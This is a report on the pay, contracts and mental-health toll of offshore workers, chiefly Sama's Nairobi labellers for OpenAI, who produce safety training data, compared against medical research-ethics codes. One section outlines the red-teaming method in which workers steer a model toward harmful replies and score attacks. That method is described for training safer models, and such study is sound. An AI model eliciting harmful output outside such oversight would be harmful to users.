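# Fair treatment of offshore data workers who produce safety training data for AI

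## The workers, their tasks and the rules of research ethics

Companies pay data workers to label, rate, write or test the material used to train and evaluate AI models. Some of this work is unrelated to safety, such as drawing boxes around pedestrians in photographs for a self-driving car. Other data workers produce the safety training signal, which consists of labels, ratings and test results used to train a model, or a filter attached to it, to recognize harmful output. To produce this signal, they have to read or look at harmful material, or get a model to generate it. The AI developers who order the work (the clients) are mostly in North America and Europe. Many workers live in Kenya, India, the Philippines and other countries where wages are low, and they usually work for an outsourcing firm or through an online platform rather than for the client.

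A similar arrangement arose in medicine decades earlier, when sponsors from rich countries began to run studies on people in poor countries, and doctors and ethicists wrote rules for such studies. How far those rules apply to data work depends a good deal on what the workers do.

### Labelling harmful material to train a filter

A filter is a separate model that checks users' messages and the main model's answers, and estimates the chance that a text breaks a rule. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one. The worker sees a passage of text and records its category from a list of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, along with a grade of severity if the category has them. For sexual content, the top grade covers material involving minors, the next covers acts that could be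 illegal in real life, and the lowest covers medical or educational text, which is acceptable.

Labellers see a much higher share of harmful text than ordinary use produces, because researchers deliberately select for it. Of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so labelling random text would do little to train the filter. The researchers therefore ran the current version of the filter over a large volume of user text and picked a mix for labelling: some random items, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the filter was least certain. For rare categories, this method, known as active learning, captured up to 22 times as many harmful samples as random selection.

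Where real examples were scarce, OpenAI had its GPT-3 model write them from templates that specified, for instance, a young teenager and a type of self-harm. People still had to read and label the results. Auditors checked a sample in each category and held regular sessions to discuss cases where they and the labellers disagreed. Training then adjusts the filter until its predictions match the labels. The main model stays unchanged, and the developer can use the filter to catch harmful text going into or coming out of it.

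### Comparing answers to train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the main model itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model's scores.

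*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the middle step for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors were shown users' requests, each with several answers. They graded each answer from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no for a list of faults, including sexual content, violent content, encouragement of terrorism or self-harm, and harmful advice. Then they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine answers produce 36.

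The reward model learns from those pairs. It assigns each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that they predict the workers' choices:

P(worker prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the worker prefers A, and a two-point lead for A means about 88%. In the last step, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. No labeller has to look at these answers, so rankings on some 33,000 prompts could shape a model's replies to requests that nobody had ranked.

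OpenAI's labellers produced less safety data than one might expect. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, and reversed the order only for the final evaluations. About 7% of the prompts in the reward model's training set counted as sensitive. Still, OpenAI screened applicants for their skill at spotting toxic, sexual or violent text, so it clearly expected them to encounter some.

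### Red-teaming

A red-teamer tries to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can find the fault and correct it through training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure at Anthropic. The red-teamer read a warning about sensitive content, wrote a short plan of attack and started a conversation with the model. At every turn, the red-teamer saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the red-teamer rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The project collected 38,961 attacks.

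Anthropic used the pairs of replies to train a preference model much like the reward model above, except that the reply the worker picked gets the lower score. It used the preference model to choose the two least harmful of 16 generated replies and show only those, and also to train models with reinforcement learning. Models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the plain models showed no such trend.

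Anthropic's companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), points out that choosing the more harmful reply at each turn steers the whole conversation towards more harm. Unlike a labeller, who is given harmful material, a red-teamer has to invent half of it and then continue the conversation as it gets worse.

All 324 of Anthropic's red-teamers were in the United States. Ganguli and colleagues paid them at or above California's minimum wage, encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate, and found through surveys that they enjoyed the task. This is weak evidence about red-teaming elsewhere because it is the employer's own account of an unusually carefully designed project. Workers suing Scale AI, a large US data firm, recalled having to talk with a chatbot about how to commit suicide or poison a person, according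 to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn. Scale AI replied that it always warns workers in advance and lets them stop a task at any time.

### How demand has shifted

By 2026, software was doing much of the initial safety labelling. For *ShieldCLIP* (2026), a project on filtering harmful images and captions, software produced the labels and 20 people checked a sample of 1,000 image-text pairs. They agreed with the software on 86% of the captions and 81% of the images. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety filter, reused safe/unsafe labels from a 2024 dataset that it describes as human-annotated, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort the unsafe items into 14 kinds of harm.

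The role of people in this work seems to be shrinking, but it probably won't disappear. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators reviewed prompts from a related dataset, and 27.5% of the prompts ended up with a different safe-or-harmful label. Retraining a classifier on the new labels raised its F1 score, a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms, from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the annotators' notes on what the user intended raised it to 0.822. These gains are small, but the share of changed labels is considerable, although some of the changes must reflect disagreement about borderline cases.

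RLHF is also no longer the only method. Lambert now treats it as one part of a longer process, alongside training on worked examples and a newer method that rewards answers whose correctness a developer can verify. Developers still rely on preference data to teach things that are hard to quantify. But as the models improve, judging their answers takes more knowledge, and Dawn reports that Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, was advertising for biologists, Malay speakers and Spanish-speaking programmers at $30 to $50 an hour. Low-paid work continues too. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, told AFP that she works for five platforms at 5 to 25 US cents per task. Grand View Research, a consultancy, put the whole data-labelling market at $3.8 billion in 2024 and forecast more than $17 billion within five years.

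### From client to worker

AI companies commonly get data work done through outsourcing firms or online platforms. An outsourcing firm hires people, often puts them in an office, and has human managers supervise them. A platform lets people sign up online and pays them by the task, and software does most of the managing. OpenAI contracted with an outsourcing firm, Sama, a Californian company with workers in Nairobi. Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, operated as a platform. In both cases, at least one company stood between the worker and the client.

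*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) traces 17 data labour firms. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe. Ten of the 17 operate in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries, and their clients are mostly American and European. Others, such as Toloka AI, have no local office and rely on remote workers. Members of the African Content Moderators Union, who took part in the research, said that a contract may call someone a "customer service representative" when the job includes labelling data.

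CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* lists India, the Philippines and Venezuela as centres of this work outside Africa, and says it usually goes to countries with low wages and many educated people out of work. The pattern appeared earlier among the labellers for InstructGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

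Nobody seems to know how many data workers there are. CBS News and AFP both write of "millions" without giving a basis for the figure. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official database or statistics for Africa. The firmer numbers are small and local. Sama employed over 3,000 people in Kenya, according to CBS News, and the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi has about 800 members. None of these figures distinguishes people who handle violent or sexual material from people who do tasks such as outlining cars.

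Much of the evidence on working conditions also comes from a related job, content moderation, which involves reviewing posts on social media platforms. Of the 81 people who answered Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire, 78 were content moderators, and only 18 of those had also labelled data. The two jobs often involve the same material, but a moderator decides whether a post stays up, often within minutes, while a labeller's decision becomes a training example.

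### Why medicine wrote rules for research in poor countries

Modern codes of research ethics began with a set of standards that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg in 1947. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee study observed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it was generally available. A US national commission discussed both cases in *The Belmont Report* of 1979 and set out three principles. Respect for persons means that people choose for themselves, with adequate information, and that those less able to choose get protection. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it.

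In discussing justice, the commission warned against selecting people for "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability". It gave the example of nineteenth-century hospitals, where poor ward patients served as research subjects while private patients got most of the improved care. The same question of who is selected and who benefits applies to data labellers in Nairobi, although they work for a wage.

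The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, its code for doctors, in 1964. In the 1990s, studies that rich countries sponsored in poor ones led to disputes over it. In 1994 a trial showed that the drug zidovudine cut the transmission of HIV from mother to child by nearly 70%. US agencies then funded further trials in developing countries in which some of the women received a placebo, while patients in US trials had access to the drug. Defenders argued that a placebo comparison gave the quickest reliable answer, and that the women would have had no treatment anyway. Critics replied that a sponsor may not use poverty to justify a lower standard than it would accept at home.

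A similar dispute recurs in data work. Sama told CBS News that it paid a fair wage for the region. Naftali Wambalo, who had worked for the company, rejected the idea that a lower wage is enough because the worker is Kenyan.

The World Medical Association moved closer to the critics' position in 2000, when it revised the Declaration of Helsinki. It said that research is justified only if the population being studied is reasonably likely to benefit, and that participants should have access to the best proven treatment afterwards. It revised the declaration again in October 2024. Its announcement, *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community*, lists global justice, community engagement and the vulnerability of participants among the changes.

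The declaration is short and general. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which works with the World Health Organization, wrote its guidelines to show how doctors could apply it where resources are scarce. The 2016 edition, *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, requires sponsors to make sure that a study responds to the health needs of the community that hosts it, and to follow standards no less stringent than those in a rich country. It also requires researchers to choose participants for scientific reasons. CIOMS notes that researchers have over-used impoverished groups in the past, partly because people in these groups would take part for relatively small stipends.

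"Ethics dumping", a more recent name for the failure these rules address, means exporting research practices that the sponsor's own country would not accept. The term comes from a European Union funding call of December 2013. The practice can be deliberate, to get around strict rules, or result from ignorance. One standard example is three cervical cancer trials in India, in which researchers left 141,000 women without known, effective screening. Critics hold that this contributed to 254 deaths.

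For data work, the test would be whether a client would run the same task in the same way at home. Lower pay alone does not fail this test, because living costs differ. Giving workers violent material without a warning, or without the freedom to skip it, comes much closer to failing, since Anthropic gave its American red-teamers both.

### Three ideas to test on data work

All these codes govern research, which the Belmont commission defined as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge. Whether data workers count as research participants is disputed, but three ideas from research ethics raise questions about their work either way.

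Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of another person, which can happen even when that person agrees to the deal and gains from it. The surplus is the total gain both sides make compared with having no deal. A labeller may be better off with the job than without it and still receive an unfairly small share of the surplus.

Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it leads a person to misjudge a serious risk and accept it. The Belmont commission added that an ordinary reward can become undue when the person is especially vulnerable. Andries Steenkamp, a leader of the San people of southern Africa, described how people signed researchers' forms in a hurry because they needed the money, and regretted it later. In data work, a wage or bonus could cloud a worker's judgement of how months of disturbing material will affect them. Higher pay would ease the worry about exploitation but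 might make undue inducement worse.

Post-trial obligations are what sponsors owe to participants and their communities once a study is over. CIOMS expects sponsors to make every effort to supply the resulting product to the host community, and in some cases to invest in local health services. A labelling contract produces no drug to supply, but it may leave a worker with lasting symptoms, and it produces labels that other developers can use for years. In 2026, for example, the *GLiGuard* team used labels from 2024. This raises the question of whether a client that keeps the labels still has some duty to the people who made them.

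## The OpenAI contracts with Sama in Nairobi, 2021 to 2022

Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama's workers in Nairobi, who labelled them to train a filter that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. This is the best-documented case of offshore safety labelling, mainly because of reporting by TIME magazine's correspondent Perrigo (2023). He reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from the two companies, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who stayed anonymous to protect their livelihoods. Both companies replied to him.

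Neither company disputes the outline of the arrangement. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama assigned around three dozen people to the work, in three teams, one for each subject. Other sources give higher counts, with about 50 workers in the Wall Street Journal podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023) and 51 in the Guardian's *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* (Rowe, 2023).

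### The work and the support

Some of the workers had started at Sama on different tasks. Bill Mulinya's team had been marking cars, trees and traffic signs in street scenes. Richard Mathenge, another team leader, had worked on laser scans for self-driving cars until Sama transferred him, according to TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*. At first Mulinya and his colleague Alex Kairu didn't know the client was OpenAI.

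According to Perrigo, the passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child sexual abuse, bestiality, suicide or torture in graphic detail. Not all of them fitted the filter's categories. In March 2022 a worker asked OpenAI whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim of a rape later seemed to take part willingly. The document Perrigo saw contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment. It's unclear whether anyone in Nairobi joined the sessions OpenAI's auditors held on disputed labels.

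Workers and Sama disagree about the daily quota. Three workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70, and OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets. The workers' figures leave two to four minutes for each passage, compared with nearly eight under Sama's. A 1,000-word passage takes about four minutes just to read, so nobody could have labelled 250 passages of that length in a shift. The Wall Street Journal reports that the first passages were no more than two sentences and that later ones ran to five or six paragraphs, so the two sides may be remembering different months.

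OpenAI valued the whole partnership at about $150,000, which at the contract rate of $12.50 an hour would pay for 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. Workers would have produced about 93,000 labels in that time at 70 a shift, or about 200,000 at 150. "Tens of thousands" of passages fits Sama's figure of 70 better, but only if most passages went to a single worker. Three dozen people working full shifts would use up 12,000 hours in about 37 working days, yet the project lasted four or five months. Perhaps the text arrived in batches with other work in between, or Sama didn't bill OpenAI for every hour.

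Sama and its workers also gave conflicting accounts of the counselling. Workers were entitled to see "wellness" counsellors, but all four of Perrigo's interviewees said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could only attend in groups, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama denied that workers could only attend in groups and said they could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on the sexual content team, told The Wall Street Journal that after he had spent eight hours reading such text, a counsellor would ask him how his day had been.

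Okinyi has described insomnia, depression and panic attacks, and his wife left him, saying he had changed. Kairu had nightmares and became afraid of people. These are the men's own accounts, without published medical records, but several workers independently gave similar accounts. Sama said its leadership hadn't known about the psychological effects. But it paid a monthly bonus for the explicit nature of the work, so it must have expected some strain.

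OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. Its "previous understanding" was that workers could get individual counselling and refuse any task without penalty, that Sama limited their exposure to explicit content, and that only people with specific training handled sensitive material. The wording suggests that OpenAI had relied on Sama's assurances. OpenAI told TheWrap that when it later asked Sama for more information about working conditions, Sama answered that it was leaving content moderation.

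### Where the $12.50 went

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. This figure is reliable because Sama has explained what it covered without disputing it, and CBS later obtained documents showing the same rate, according to *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, Rev's transcript of the CBS programme.

Most of the workers were agents, the most junior grade. Sama paid them a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. The bonus was 41% of basic pay, which gave agents a strong financial reason to stay on the project. They could also earn commission for accuracy and speed. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, earned more.

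The table compares hourly pay after tax with OpenAI's rate and with $1.52 an hour, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time.

| Source and worker | Take-home pay per hour | Share of the $12.50 | Compared with $1.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo: agent, lowest | $1.32 | 10.6% | 87% |
| Perrigo: agent who beat every target | $1.44 | 11.5% | 95% |
| Perrigo: quality analyst, highest | $2.00 | 16.0% | 132% |
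| Sama: lowest | $1.46 | 11.7% | 96% |
| Sama: highest | $3.74 | 29.9% | 246% |

Perrigo and Sama give similar figures for the lowest pay, but Sama's top figure of $3.74 an hour is much higher than Perrigo's. Sama wouldn't say which jobs paid near that much, so the figure is little guide to what a typical labeller earned. Mathenge recalled pay of about $1 an hour, sometimes less, which is below both ranges, but Perrigo's figures deserve more weight because he had payslips.

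By Perrigo's figures, an agent who beat every target could still take home less than the minimum wage for a receptionist. The real gap was probably smaller, because take-home pay is after tax and legal minimums are normally stated before tax. Sama told Quartz Africa, in a statement that Condia quotes, that its workers got $210 to $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage and well above a living wage. But Kenya has no universal minimum wage, and a receptionist on the minimum of $1.52 an hour would earn $210 in about 15 nine-hour shifts, so Sama must have been using the minimum for a lower-paid occupation.

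The labeller's share was 11%, and the other 89% had to cover costs as well as any profit for Sama. Sama says the $12.50 covered infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of the labellers, their quality analysts and their team leaders. Tax on the wages also had to come out of it. Sama has published no breakdown, so its margin is unknown.

In its statement to Quartz Africa, Sama also put a comparable American wage at $30 to $45 an hour. The rate OpenAI paid, which included Sama's overheads, was less than half the lower figure.

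OpenAI said it hadn't known how little of the fee reached the workers, and told TheWrap it believed its contractors at Sama were getting $12.50. Some of the fee had to cover Sama's offices and managers, so OpenAI can't have looked closely at how Sama divided the money.

### The image pilot and the end of the contracts

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, which involved collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under US law. OpenAI told Perrigo that labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer, but didn't say what these images were for. Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images and received $787.50, or 56 cents an image. A billing document lists some of them under "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Others came under "C3", which includes rape and bestiality, and "V3", which covers graphic death and serious injury.

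The companies blamed each other. Sama said that the agreement hadn't mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories only after the work had begun. Sama's East African staff raised concerns, and the company ended the pilot, gave notice on all its other OpenAI projects and dismissed the employees who had failed to vet the request. OpenAI said that it had never wanted C4 images and that they were collected because of a miscommunication. It said it hadn't opened them, so it couldn't confirm what they showed. The billing document supports the claim that Sama delivered images labeled C4, but it doesn't show who asked for them. OpenAI's denial covers only the C4 images, and it confirmed that the batch included the other categories.

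Four employees said that managers instead attributed the cancellation to Perrigo's investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, which TIME had published on 14 February. Moderators on that work watched executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing fits both explanations, and both may be true.

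Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end, which is why OpenAI paid about $150,000 instead of the full $200,000. Sama later told The Standard only that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI" (*Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*). The statement omits the three text contracts, on which Sama's staff had worked for months.

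One employee recalled that when the project ended and managers said Sama no longer wanted to expose workers to disturbing content, the workers replied that "it was a way to provide for our families". Most moved to other work at Sama without the $70 bonus, which had made up 29% of an agent's combined basic pay and bonus. Others lost their jobs. Sama offered Kairu a role labelling pictures of cars, but his mental health was getting worse, and he told the Guardian he wished someone had followed up to ask how he was.

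In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all work with sensitive content, including a $3.9 million contract with Facebook. The decision eliminated about 200 jobs in Nairobi. Sama kept its business labelling images for computer vision, but the broadcaster Radio Generation reported in 2026 that it had since made further job cuts.

### The petition to Kenya's parliament

Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya petitioned the National Assembly on 11 July 2023, with support from the lawyer Mercy Mutemi and Foxglove, a British non-profit. Two months earlier, about 150 workers from several companies had voted to form a content moderators' union, and lawsuits against Meta and Sama over Facebook moderation were already in the Kenyan courts.

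The petitioners said that Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job" (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). They also said that they had received no psychosocial support during the project. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Okinyi and Mathenge, who each told reporters about counselling sessions and complained about their quality. The evidence that support was poor is therefore stronger than the evidence that there was none.

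They asked parliament to investigate Sama and the other firms in Kenya that do such work for large technology companies, to examine the Ministry of Labour's role, and to withdraw the licences of companies that contribute to exploitation. They also wanted three changes to the law:

- new rules on outsourcing harmful and dangerous technology work
- protection for outsourced workers in the Employment Act
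- recognition of exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard

The last of these would have put disturbing text under the same kind of law as dust or dangerous machinery.

In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, OpenAI called the labelling "challenging work" and the workers' efforts "immensely valuable", and said it sets and shares its own ethical and wellness standards for data annotators. It didn't respond to the specific claims about missing support and mental illness.

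There is no record that parliament took up the petition. The Kenyan National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 118 petitions presented between November 2022 and 20 August 2026. None comes from the four workers, and none concerns Sama or OpenAI. The list is missing nearly 30 serial numbers for 2023, so the clerks may have numbered the petition without anyone presenting it to the house.

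Parliament acted on other petitions about technology in those years. A petition from a member of the public to ban TikTok reached the house in August 2023, a month after the workers filed theirs. A committee reported on it in September 2024, and the house adopted the report in February 2026. Motorcycle riders who work through ride-hailing apps petitioned for legal recognition and protection in September 2024. A committee reported within about five months, and the house adopted its report by April 2025.

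## Pay, contracts and secrecy across countries

Workers in the Philippines, Colombia, Ghana and Venezuela report low pay, insecure work and secrecy like those on Sama's project for OpenAI. But most of the numbers come from Kenya and are about social media moderators, so there is much less evidence about how other companies treat people who label harmful material for AI.

Sama was probably unusual in putting its workers in an office and paying them by the month. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers find small tasks on online platforms and count as independent providers.

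### Who took part in the studies

Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) covers the widest range of countries. The human rights organisation interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. They included 42 people at firms under contract to Meta, 24 at firms working for TikTok's owner ByteDance, and only 17 at firms working for OpenAI, according to Altiorem's summary, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. The figures most often quoted from the report are individual workers' statements, so they show that a practice exists somewhere but not how common it is. OpenAI replied that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms*.

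The questionnaire by Pidoux and colleagues has firmer numbers but a narrower sample. The African Content Moderators Union distributed it through its own network, and five of the union's leaders are co-authors. Of the 81 respondents, 67 were out of work. Nearly all who gave a location lived in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. The results therefore mostly describe Sama's former moderators and are weak evidence of whether other firms resemble Sama.

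*Life After Meta* (2026) reports an anonymous survey of labellers by WageIndicator, which collects data on pay, and Nairobi's Data Labelers Association. The survey got 57 complete responses. At the time, Sama was laying off more than 1,000 people because Meta had ended its contract. The layoffs probably made respondents more worried about their jobs, but gave them little reason to misstate the previous month's earnings.

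In the Data Workers' Inquiry, nineteen data workers from countries including Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Brazil did the research themselves. They interviewed colleagues or described their own jobs, and published the results as reports, films and comics. These accounts are useful for understanding how a problem arises, but not for estimating how many people it affects.

None of these projects surveyed workers in India, although CBS News lists it among the main centres of data work. Most of the authors also campaign for the workers or belong to their unions. The findings deserve more weight where documents or company replies support them.

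### Pay against minimum and living wages

Most of the labellers in WageIndicator's survey earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, although no minimum wage formally covers their work. After adjusting for hours, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned that much. The survey had fewer than 60 respondents, so a few people could change these percentages substantially.

Far fewer earned enough to live on. WageIndicator calculates a "Living Tariff", the pay a self-employed person needs to cover living costs and work costs such as internet access, electricity and insurance. Two in ten men and none of the women earned that much.

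The table compares those earnings with pay in contracts that Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) obtained from two outsourcing firms for *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*. The dollar figures use an exchange rate of 130 shillings to the dollar.

| Source and workers | Monthly pay in shillings | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| WageIndicator: women labelling data, average | 21,850 | $168 |
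| WageIndicator: men labelling data, average | 26,107 | $201 |
| Tighanimine and colleagues: two workers at Teleperformance | 30,000 and 36,000 | $231 and $277 |
| Tighanimine and colleagues: two moderators at Sama | 60,000 each, including a 20,000 allowance | $462 |

The labellers' averages cover only their main platform or employer and include people who work very different hours, so they aren't strictly comparable with the contract salaries. Sama gave its moderators a basic salary of 40,000 shillings, nearly twice the 21,000 it paid agents on the OpenAI project, who seem to have been near the bottom of the company's pay scale. The moderators may have earned more partly because Sama wanted people who knew a particular country's politics and culture, as one of the contracts specified.

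In Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire, 34 of the 58 people who answered the pay question earned between $251 and $500 a month, and 13 earned less. Nine respondents earned more than $500, all of whom had worked for Sama. The study compares these earnings with average earnings in Kenya of $590, which is a demanding comparison because high earners pull an average up.

There are fewer figures from other countries:

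- **Philippines:** Workers who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI said they earned less than the legal minimum, with no health insurance or paid leave. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, cites this from a 2025 report in Equal Times.
- **Colombia:** The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) recalls its earlier investigation with TIME, in which TikTok moderators at Teleperformance described pay of $10 a day and punitive deductions.
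- **Ghana:** One worker told Equidem that a performance bonus made up 72% of his income and that he couldn't live on the base salary, according to Altiorem.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed at least 134 data workers, 120 of whom labelled data. Twenty-seven of the respondents earned under $100 a month before tax. Some of them may have worked only a few hours a week, so their hourly rates weren't necessarily low.

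The companies dispute accounts of low pay. Scale AI told AFP (2025) that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Appen, another large data firm, told Silva that it had introduced new rates so that everyone gets at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Both sides could be right if companies calculate hourly pay using only the time workers spend on tasks, while workers also count the time they spend looking for tasks.

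### What the jobs are worth to workers

The best evidence in favour of the jobs comes from a randomised trial in Nairobi, which Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) ran with Sama and describe in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. They offered 286 applicants a course in digital work, offered 548 the course and a referral for a job at Sama, and used the rest as a control group (J-PAL, *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*). Applicants who got both the training and the referral did better than the control group.

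Referrals were random, so Sama picking the most capable applicants can't explain the gain. This makes the trial stronger evidence than any of the surveys on whether a job at Sama is better than the alternatives. But the researchers published it six months before the OpenAI contracts began, and it tested ordinary digital work together with training, so it doesn't show whether labelling descriptions of child abuse leaves a person better off.

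Workers' own accounts also suggest that the jobs have value. The Pulitzer Center described platform work during Venezuela's economic crisis as a lifeline for people with no other options, who then had to put up with pay cuts and suspended accounts. The Kenyan workers in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) want companies to treat them better, not to abolish the jobs. Most respondents to WageIndicator's survey had a bachelor's degree, so they probably do this work as much because graduate jobs are scarce as because of the work itself.

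### Quotas, monitoring and unpaid hours

Outsourcing firms monitor workers closely. Kenyan moderators told AlgorithmWatch that software tracked their tasks per hour, accuracy, decision speed and idle time. Managers used these figures to set shifts and bonuses and to decide whose contracts to renew. Participants in consultations for *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ, also described firms using live video to check that people were working.

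The best-known quota comes from a Colombian moderator whose employer worked for Meta and ByteDance. He told Equidem that he had to get through 700 to 1,000 cases per shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025). These figures don't fit together very well, because even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes, less than half of an eight-hour shift. Perhaps the 7 to 12 seconds covered only the decision itself, and loading cases, breaks and other duties took up the rest of the shift. Foxglove reports a similar pace in Ghana, where moderators sometimes had 20 seconds for a video.

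Labelling text for OpenAI was slower than moderation, at two to nearly eight minutes a passage, depending on which account of the quota is right. Moderation quotas are therefore a poor guide to the pace of safety labelling, though workers in either job can lose money for missing a target.

In the contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained, bonuses could reach 20% of gross monthly salary. Equidem found cases where bonuses made up as much as 70% of total pay, and it recommends a cap of 25%.

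A worker can't easily challenge a missing bonus. The contracts tie it to "achievement of set targets" without saying what the targets are. Workers said they never saw their scores, and some got no bonus even though they had met their targets. One Sama worker's annual review recorded a performance rating of 0 and a raise of 1,400 shillings.

Scoring may also affect the quality of workers' decisions. Aman, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, told AlgorithmWatch that during the war there he had to judge posts that could have been either hate speech or news. The system flagged ambiguous posts, which hurt moderators' accuracy scores and bonuses. If a labelling firm scores its workers this way, they have a reason to choose the answer the checker expects, even when the developer would learn more from a disagreement.

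Data workers are not paid for much of their working time. In Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire, 44% of respondents had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 61% said they worked that long. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, concluded that employees of outsourcing firms barely earn more than the minimum wage, especially once their unpaid work is included (*In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi*, 2025).

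Women labellers in WageIndicator's survey worked an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. For someone paid for 45 hours a week, that would reduce hourly earnings by about 9%. Equidem also heard of 20-hour working days, which must be exceptional because nobody could keep them up for long.

### What the contracts say

Workers often have no copy of their contract. Tighanimine and colleagues found that they can request one under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply. The law can cover workers in Africa if their employer operates in Europe. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has offices in the Netherlands.

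Five former workers sent requests, three to Teleperformance and two to Sama. Both companies first answered that Kenyan law applied. Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link and referred all three to an online payslip system, but two of them no longer had a login. The workers sent requests and reminders from November 2024 to March 2025. Three eventually received contracts, and a fourth received an appointment letter. The two from Sama also received their non-disclosure agreements.

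The documents contain little detail about the work. Teleperformance hired one man as a "Swahili customer representative" and told him he would only be translating, but he ended up moderating content. In the only description of duties from Sama, the company asks the worker to "resolve inquiries empathetically" and mentions "potentially abusive content", but never uses the words "content moderation" or warns that the material could be traumatic. The OpenAI labellers made a similar complaint in their petition to Kenya's parliament, so vague job descriptions were probably not confined to one project.

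Teleperformance's contracts set a working week of 45 to 48 hours and let managers add hours. Sama's contracts set a 45-hour week and required staff to work at other times "as may be necessary" without extra pay. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year each time, then for one week, then for three months.

The sample included only five people, all of whom had already spoken publicly about their working conditions. But a large company is unlikely to write a separate contract for each moderator, so the same clauses probably applied to many of their colleagues.

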